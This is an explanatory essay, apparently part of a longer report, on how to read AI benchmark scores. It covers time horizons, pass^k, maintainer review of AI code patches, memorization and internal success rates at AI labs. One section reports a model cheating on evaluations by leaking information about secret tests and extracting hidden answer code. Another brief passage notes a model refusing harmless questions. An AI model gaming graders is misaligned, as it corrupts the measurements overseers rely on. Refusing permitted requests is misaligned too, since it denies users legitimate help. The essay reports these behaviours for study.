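Random errors in the human times inflate the 50% horizons of the best models, because the longest tasks in a noisy list are more likely to be overestimates. They also weaken the measured relationship between length and success, which flattens the curve and makes the 80% horizon too short. Barry estimated the size of these effects by adding more noise to the human times and extrapolating back to zero noise. For the standard curve, this cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. He warns against relying on these figures, because adding the same amount of noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the 50% horizon.

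In late November, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) published a broader check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR doesn't use this information. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. This correction moves the horizons in the opposite direction from Barry's, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

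If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. In the worked example, a predicted 50% would become 64% or 36%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect doubling times, however. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

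Task length, even when measured perfectly, is the time a person new to the project would need. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the code might need much less time. A company that enters its own staff's usual times into the curve will therefore get success probabilities that are too high.

Other kinds of work need their own curves. In its January note, METR reports that horizons on mathematics were similar to those on software, but horizons on tasks that require using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate, although one would expect expensive jobs to take longer. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. The link between length and success can also be weak for work outside benchmarks.

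### Hours as another way to write a score

Gregory Lewis, in an August 2026 critique of AI capability scales, found that a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential of its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completes. A simplified version of the task set explains why. If the tasks were spread evenly over the roughly 17 doublings in length between one second and 30 hours, a model whose horizon doubled would shift its success curve one doubling to the right and complete about one seventeenth more of the tasks, or six percentage points. Each further six points would double the horizon again.

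On such a benchmark, a gap of six points between two models would mean one has twice the other's horizon. The number of points per doubling depends on the mix of task lengths. If half the tasks took between 30 minutes and two hours, a model whose horizon was passing through that range would gain far more points per doubling. This rate can't be calculated for a benchmark without human completion times. The task lengths in METR's real set aren't evenly spread, so the six-point figure is only an illustration.

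Nguyen and Fithian found something similar for fitted ability, the parameter a. They multiplied the abilities from their elaborate model by one constant, added another, and raised two to the result. The resulting numbers explained 99.6% of the variation in METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale, and matched them more closely than the horizons from their own model did. METR's horizons may thus be better understood as ability scores expressed as times. They rank models well and show the trend, but reading them as times can be misleading when the horizon is a few minutes.

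A 2026 method called BRIDGE works in the other direction, estimating how difficult tasks are from which models solve them and then inferring how long a person would need. This could supply task lengths for the many benchmarks that lack human completion times, and save much of the expense of paying professionals to spend days on test tasks. But the inference works only where difficulty rises clearly with length. In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, 3-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally difficult for models, so model results can't be used to tell them apart. Lengths inferred this way also can't serve as independent evidence that length predicts success.

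### What a doubled horizon adds on a fixed task

When a model's 50% horizon doubles and the slope b stays the same, the log-odds of success rise by b at every task length. In the worked example, b is 0.462, so the odds are multiplied by 1.59. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the original data, b is 0.597 and the odds are multiplied by 1.82. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, doubling the horizon halves that rate, and the new probability of success is the square root of the old one.

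| Chance before (%) | After one doubling, b = 0.462 (%) | After one doubling, b = 0.597 (%) | After one doubling, constant failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| 50 | 61 | 64 | 71 |
| 80 | 86 | 88 | 89 |
| 95 | 97 | 97 | 97 |

Doubling a model's horizon raises its success rate on tasks of any given length by at most 12 percentage points with the slope from the example, and at most 15 with the steeper one. Most of the gain probably comes from tasks where the model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, since only about a third of GPT-5's tasks near its horizon had mixed results.

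A year of progress at the November pace is 3.3 doublings. If the slope remained 0.462, the best model's success rate would rise over that year from 50% to 82% at one task length, and from 20% to 54% at a longer one. Getting from 50% to 99% would take ten doublings, or three years at that pace, although the curve is least reliable near 99%. Kwa mentions that for some tasks anything below 98% is useless, as a reason why a long horizon doesn't mean people can delegate everything shorter. The published horizons are of little help in predicting when models will be ready for such tasks.

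## From average success to repeated success

A success rate of 80%, whether it comes from a benchmark score or an 80% time horizon, is an average over tasks. An erratic model could reach it by having an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while an all-or-nothing model could reach it by always succeeding on 80% of tasks and always failing on the rest. If each model attempts a randomly chosen task five times, the erratic model has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of succeeding every time. The all-or-nothing model has an 80% chance, because if it succeeds at a task once, it always does.

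If p is a model's chance of success on one task and the runs are independent, its chance of k successes in a row on that task is p^k. For a task picked at random, the chance is the average of p^k over all the tasks. This is larger than the kth power of the average p, unless every task has the same p. With a score of 80%, the chance of five successes in a row could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 80%.

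Real models usually fall somewhere between having the same chance of success on every task and always succeeding on some tasks while always failing on the others. For example, on METR's tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, its average success rate was also 50%, and it would succeed five times in a row on 34% of all the tasks. With a 50% chance on every task, that figure would be 3%.

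These differences can outweigh a score gap. An all-or-nothing model that scores 70% succeeds five times in a row on 70% of tasks, while an erratic model that scores 76% does so on only 25%.

The distribution of success rates across tasks matters only when the same task is repeated. If a company gives a model five different tasks, each picked independently, the chance that all five succeed is 33% for both models that average 80%. An average score is therefore enough to estimate the chance of success on unrelated jobs that resemble the benchmark's tasks, but not on a job that recurs every day.

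### pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of repeated success, pass^k, in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. It is the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. For a whole benchmark, each is an average over the tasks:

pass^k = average of p^k

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

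The erratic model has a pass@5 of 99.97%, compared with 80% for the all-or-nothing model, which reverses their order on pass^5.

Which measure to use depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can recognize a success. A mathematician who has a computer check each proof can let a model try 20 times and keep the one that works, so pass@20 is the relevant figure. The same measure applies to an attacker who can keep trying to break into a system. An agent that issues refunds without supervision needs a high pass^k, because a wrong refund goes out before anyone can retry. If a person has to check every attempt, retries also take up that person's time. Milletarì and Kundu add that repeated attempts at long tasks can use a lot of time and computing even when one eventually works.

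To estimate either measure, one runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for one task are

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model succeeds in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Every choice contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. For example, if a task's true success rate is 50%, pass^4 is 6%, but the method's estimates from six runs average 13%.

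### How many tasks and how many repeats

In November 2026, Milletarì and Kundu of Microsoft published a framework that treats a benchmark as a sample from a larger population of tasks, whose success probabilities form a distribution. It estimates the average and spread of this distribution, along with pass@k and pass^k, each with a margin of error. It has three levels: repeated runs of a task, tasks within a scenario such as retail or banking, and scenarios.

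With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

τ²/M + q/(M × N)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), which measures randomness between runs. More runs per task reduce only the second term. For the erratic model, τ² is 0 and q is 0.16, while for the all-or-nothing model, τ² is 0.16 and q is 0. With one run per task, the total variance is the same for both models, so a single run of a benchmark can't distinguish them, however many tasks the benchmark has.

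Counting repeated runs as new tasks makes results look much too precise. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5.

Milletarì and Kundu don't set a minimum number of tasks or repeats, except that estimating pass^k takes at least k runs per task. But their formulas give the numbers needed for any target. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a standard error of two percentage points requires:

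| Runs per task | Tasks needed for the average score | Tasks needed for pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | not possible |
| 5 | 292 | 347 |
| 10 | 250 | 228 |
| Unlimited | 208 | 158 |

With a fixed number of runs, adding new tasks improves the estimate of the average score more than repeating tasks does. Running 625 tasks once is as informative as running 292 tasks five times, which takes 1,460 runs. Estimating pass^5, however, requires repeated runs.

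Showing that a model is reliable on one task takes much more testing. A model that passes five runs out of five could have a true success rate as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would pass all of the next five runs only 5% of the time.

### Repeated success on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency both between runs and between versions of a question. Its questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, layout or similar details. Google's researchers ran every question six times. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models averaged 86%:

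| Model | Single try (%) | Same question four times (%) | Four versions, four times each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

The best models' average score falls only from 97% to 95.5% when they must answer the same question correctly four times, so they nearly always get a given question either right every time or wrong every time. Most of the drop to 86% comes from requiring correct answers to the variants as well. Failing one version is only weakly related to failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if results on the four versions were completely independent.

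Recurring jobs are rarely identical. Each new invoice has different names and amounts, so it is more like a variant than a rerun. A company that tests a model by running one invoice 20 times could therefore overestimate how well the model will handle the next 20 invoices.

Small score gaps also grow quickly under the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try, by 9.7 when both must answer the same question correctly four times, and by 29.4 when they must get all 16 answers right. About four points of the 29.4-point gap come from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer some harmless questions. For the same reason, a modest improvement in the average can raise the strict score much more. When Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning, its single-try score rose by 4.7 points and its strict score by 17.4.

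The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test group had answered wrongly at least once, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use, so the 86% is not an estimate of reliability on everyday requests. People got 91% of the original questions right without calculators or other tools, but nobody tested them on repeats or variants, so the comparison doesn't show that people are more reliable.

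### Repeated success in agents

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, have more opportunities to go wrong than a model answering one question. Milletarì and Kundu applied their framework to Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in booking, car insurance, consulting, retail and banking support. They compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The average score rose by 4 to 14.5 percentage points in each of the five areas. But the chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) showed no significant difference, and the chance of at least one in 20 (pass@20) was almost the same before and after. Estimates of the chance that all k attempts succeed (pass^k) improved more clearly.

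The higher average therefore came mainly from tasks that the model could already solve some of the time. A gap of the same size could also come from tasks that the weaker model never solves, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two cases. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, although some of these changes are due to chance.

The broadest study of agents' consistency, Princeton's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on jobs such as web research, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding another 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident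 they were in their answers.

They used these results to calculate an overall reliability score, which averages three components. Consistency measures whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, steps and costs. Robustness compares accuracy under altered conditions with normal accuracy. Predictability uses the Brier score to compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call this difference the "capability-reliability gap".

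The way the reliability score is calculated makes the gap look larger than it is. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists agents with accuracies from 16.7% to 80%, but their reliability scores only range from 0.69 to 0.87. Weak agents already have high reliability scores because consistent failure counts as consistency. For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate, so an agent that always fails gets the same perfect 1 as one that always succeeds. The agent with 16.7% accuracy averages 0.80 on this measure, while one with 66.5% accuracy averages 0.69. Many agents are also close to the maximum score for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement.

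It is possible to recover a measure of repeated success from the published figures. Since (2p − 1)² equals 4p² − 4p + 1, an agent's accuracy and its outcome consistency together determine the average of p², and from that one can estimate pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. Assuming that both published figures average over the same tasks in the same way, this gives:

| Accuracy (%) | Outcome consistency | Estimated pass^2 (%) | Chance of repeating a success (%) |
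|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 | 0.80 | 10 | 63 |
| 50.3 | 0.55 | 36 | 72 |
| 66.5 | 0.69 | 57 | 85 |
| 80.0 | 0.85 | 75 | 94 |

More accurate agents are therefore much better at succeeding twice. The same is true of successive versions of models on *Humanity's First Exam*. For example, Claude Fable's single-try score rose from 86% in version 5.1 to 93% in version 5.2, and its strict score rose from 50% to 74%.

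Higher average scores have thus brought more repeated success, but not a matching improvement in other aspects of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Rewording the instructions still lowered some models' accuracy considerably. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they are no better at identifying which tasks they have failed, so their stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking.

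These results are limited because the study used only 26 tasks from τ-bench and one scaffold per benchmark. Where possible, the researchers also turned off the random sampling that models use to choose words, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Figures from the study's first draft are not comparable with the current ones because an error in the formula gave zero consistency to every task with mixed results, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in their files or online.

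Rabanser and colleagues also defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that developers keep making harder benchmarks. Below 100% accuracy, two agents with the same score can need different precautions. If an agent always fails on the same kinds of task, a company can give those tasks to people and automate the rest, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything it does.

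## Work that passes automatic tests but fails human review

So far, a success has meant an output that the benchmark's grader accepts, but a user may judge the same output by a stricter standard. In programming, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests can show that the code gives the right results for those inputs, but not that it works on other inputs, follows the project's conventions, or will be clear to other programmers.

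METR (2025) gives an example from stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. Its code passed the project's 26 test cases. But the model wrote too few tests, the documentation and formatting fell short of the project's standards, and the code duplicated an existing library function. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

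A patch (a proposed code change) can also solve a problem too narrowly. In another task, which involved type aliases (alternative names for kinds of data), Claude's patch handled ordinary aliases but ignored any special treatment a user had set up for an alias. Two of the project's tests caught the omission, but the patch would have passed if their author had not thought of that case.

### What maintainers would accept

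In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) measured how often AI patches that pass automatic tests fail human review. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging means accepting it.) METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest, all projects from which the benchmark draws its tasks. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests.

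METR mixed in 47 human patches and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers reviewed the patches much as they would at work, except that they ignored missing tests and couldn't run the projects' automatic checks. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all 47 had passed the tests and the projects had previously merged them.

The AI patches did considerably worse than the human ones. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks and produced a patch that the maintainers would merge on about 21%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that had passed. To allow for the reviewers' strictness, METR divides this figure by the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, which gives about 55%. METR bases its summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged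 on this adjusted figure.

METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the adjustment because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could be from about 55 to 81%, which would put the adjusted acceptance rate between 46 and 68%. The comparison with people is also uneven, because human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, so the results describe a model's first submission rather than the best it could do.

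Maintainers rejected some patches only for poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that didn't work properly. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than 3.7's, though more of its rejected patches were rejected for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

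We can't tell from this study whether newer models are closing the gap. After the adjustment, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn's tasks taken alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study is more than a year old. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller research updates, listed no repeat of the study with newer models.

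### METR's earlier comparison

METR's 2025 study compared algorithmic scoring, in which a program checks the result, with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the whole piece of work is usable. It used 18 tasks, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found that none could be merged as it was, including four that had passed the tests.

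| Problem | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests (%) | Share of the 4 patches that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100 | 25 |
| Too few tests | 91 | 100 |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89 | 75 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73 | 75 |
| Other problems with code quality | 64 | 50 |

The patches that passed had about as many kinds of problem as those that failed, apart from problems with the core function. But four patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Even if reviewers accepted half of all passing patches, they would reject four in a row about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't contradict the 37% in the later study. The 2025 tasks also gave reviewers more to object to, because the original human changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

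A rejected patch can still be useful. METR estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such tasks. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. Both projects are also mature and have high standards, whereas a small internal tool might not need much documentation.

### From pass rate to acceptance rate

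If a model's pass rate is its benchmark score, its acceptance rate is

acceptance rate = pass rate × share of passing work accepted + failure rate × share of failing work accepted

METR set the last term to zero because it found few good patches that the tests had rejected. Its reviewers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. OpenAI found many more such tests in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. In 35.5% of the tasks it reviewed, the tests required particular code details and so rejected working solutions, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were likely to have faults, while METR's 27 tasks were not a random sample and were too few to rule out a rate of nearly 20%. If a model passes 70% of tasks and reviewers would accept a tenth of its failures,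 the last term adds three percentage points.

With that term left at zero, the models that score 70% and 76% could compare in any of these ways:

| Passing work accepted, 70% model (%) | Passing work accepted, 76% model (%) | Acceptance rates (%) | Lead of the 76% model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 35 and 38 | 3 |
| 50 | 60 | 35 and 45.6 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 46 | 35 and 35 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 35 and 30.4 | −4.6 |

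A six-point lead on the tests disappears if reviewers accept 46% of the better model's passing work instead of 50%. METR reviewed about 60 passing patches for most models, so each acceptance rate has a standard error of around six points. Detecting a four-point difference would take more than a thousand reviewed patches per model.

The acceptance rates of real models may well differ by this much. METR calculated each model's 50% time horizon once from the test results and once from the maintainers' decisions:

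| Model | Tasks passed | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the automatic tests but behind it in the maintainers' reviews, which fits its weaker code quality. This reversal is only suggestive because these time horizons are partly extrapolations from SWE-bench's narrow range of task lengths. METR is confident only that the tests overstate the horizons by a lot.

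The share of work accepted also depends on who reviews it. After the adjustment, the gap between test scores and acceptance was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, we can't tell whether its larger gap comes from the project's standards or the reviewer's. A company would have to measure the share with its own reviewers.

Even work that reviewers accept may not do what it should. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen improved performance, while nine brought no significant gain or made it worse. For 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was not evidence of an improvement.

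### Answers seen in training

A model can also pass by reproducing a solution from its training data. SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, and developers train models on public code, so the training data may include test material, which researchers call contamination. To check for it, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini reproduced the fix, including the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone.

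OpenAI does not estimate how many points memorization adds to a score, and a model that can recall a fix when probed for it may not use it during a test. But memorization could have a large effect on a score gap. Suppose two models would each solve 70% of new tasks, and one has memorized the solutions to a fifth of the benchmark. It would solve all of those tasks and 70% of the rest, scoring 76%, six points above the other model even though the two would do equally well on new tasks.

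Human review doesn't correct for memorization, because a memorized solution is a copy of one that people have already accepted. New or private tasks are a better remedy. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "flawed" and says it cuts off internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the solution. These precautions prevent copying during the test, but they can't remove what a model has already learned.

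METR's time-horizon tasks may have the same problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin checked 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from HCAST, its largest collection. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. He concludes that memorization has inflated the results. That is plausible, but a model doesn't necessarily remember a solution just because it is public.

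### Exploiting the grader

Models can also pass by exploiting the grader. In June, METR (2026) reported finding more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

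The model's estimated 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | More than 270 | Not given |

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. This is right for predicting how often the model does the task properly under those conditions, but it may understate what the model could do if the loophole were closed. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes nearly all the evidence about some of the longest tasks, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates reliable.

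How often a model cheats depends on the scaffold and the wording of the instructions, so a rate measured in one test may not apply in another. Unlike memorized solutions, exploits can be caught by a careful reviewer, at least when they are visible in the finished work or the record of the run. A user who relies only on automatic checks would accept them as successes.

### Are benchmark tasks too tidy?

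Witkin's main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic even when a model solves them honestly. A program scores every task, and none involves working with other agents. A single mistake rarely causes failure, resources are usually sufficient, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it. He takes this list from METR's own paper, which also rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its headline result.

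The 30% figure is out of date, because the paper covered models only up to early 2025. The figure also combines the effects of messiness and length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* separates them, and finds that each additional point of messiness lowered success by about eight percentage points compared with what a task's length would predict. However, models improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. This supports METR's view that the trend is real even if the level is too high, but only for mildly messy work, because none of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness. The paper rates writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

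METR concedes much of the criticism. On its time horizons page, it calls its tasks "much 'cleaner'" than real work. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa explains that this is hard to avoid because developers can train models on any task with an automatic grader, and they do so extensively. Kwa argues that to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, METR would have to create more realistic training environments than the AI companies have.

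Kwa still defends the long-run growth rate, which he considers more important than any single model's horizon. Witkin doubts that rate because he thinks the human times are inflated by different amounts on different tasks. METR paid people by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. On some issues from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired professionals. If specialists would save the most time on long tasks, true growth would be slower than it looks. Kwa replies that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that vary with task length would hardly affect the doubling time over the whole period. He accepts that misjudging the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

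A model that fails the benchmark's tidy tasks will probably fail messier versions of them too, so the results are at least useful for ruling models out. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the benchmark. The results are much weaker evidence that a model will succeed where instructions are vague and other people are involved. Open-ended tasks like those METR added in November 2026 would be better evidence, but they often need human graders, which makes it expensive to collect enough results to fit a curve.

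## Success rates measured on real work

METR's maintainers reviewed patches for problems that their projects had already solved. Records of jobs that somebody needed done, with a verdict on each, are a closer counterpart to the finished games behind a chess engine's curve. OpenAI has such records for its own researchers, who give tasks to coding agents throughout the day.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

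OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measured success on delegated tasks. An agentic AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. To compare tasks of similar difficulty, OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups from January to July. But over the last six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

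In November, OpenAI published new estimates with an updated method, this time of success without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for March and October:

| Estimated human time | March (%) | October (%) | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 | 1.28 |

Tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, so the table also shows how quickly success declines with length. The log-odds of success fell by 0.46 between the groups in October, almost exactly the slope in the earlier example of a model with an eight-hour horizon, and by 0.69 in March. Two groups are very few for estimating a slope, but the decline looks much like the one on METR's benchmark tasks.

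The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. The odds of success differ by a factor of 11. With a slope of 0.46, task length would have to differ by a factor of 38 to change the odds that much.

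*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which isn't quite right because the 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. If half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October still involved an intervention, agents would have succeeded on 35% of those tasks without help and on 70% when assisted successes are included. The unassisted rate is the one to compare with METR's curve, because nobody helps the models in METR's tests. Someone who plans to supervise an agent may care more about the rate that includes assisted successes.

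### Missing outcomes and changing requests

OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and the chart of progress also left out points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If, for example, the classifier can't determine the outcome of one task in five, and 46% of the others succeed, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Researchers may abandon a failing session without comment, which would put the true rate in the lower part of that range, but they may also take a good result and move on without saying so.

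Classifier errors pull extreme success rates toward the middle. If the classifier misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an observed success rate of 79% would correspond to a true rate of 86%, and an observed 13% to a true rate of 4%. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI cautions. If they split their requests evenly between monitoring and inference code, the agents would succeed on 52% of them. If they then learned what agents are good at and chose monitoring for 70% of their requests, the success rate would rise to 63% with no change in the model.

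There is also evidence that requests have changed in the other direction, toward more ambitious work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports on use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this change, because a three-hour task can be routine or completely new. So we can't tell whether changing requests make the agents' improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

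Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It isn't comparable to a success rate because it measures a share of all work, including tasks Claude wasn't given. Claude could lead 26% of the work by receiving half of the tasks and succeeding on about half of those, or by receiving about a quarter and succeeding on nearly all of them.

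Success rates also help to interpret announcements about what AI can do. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the October slope continued beyond eight hours, an agent would have about a 17% chance of completing a 24-hour task without help. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's system works under human direction, and a system that can complete some tasks of that length may still fail at most of them.

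### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. It compares 80% time horizons, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For matched models, the horizon extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A second estimate, for the best models as of September 1, was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

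Dividing 26.7 hours by these factors gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google on real tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

The 12-minute figure is plausible. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of OpenAI's two groups of tasks, a line through their October success rates reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. But this is a long extrapolation, and if the success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the result would be 24 minutes.

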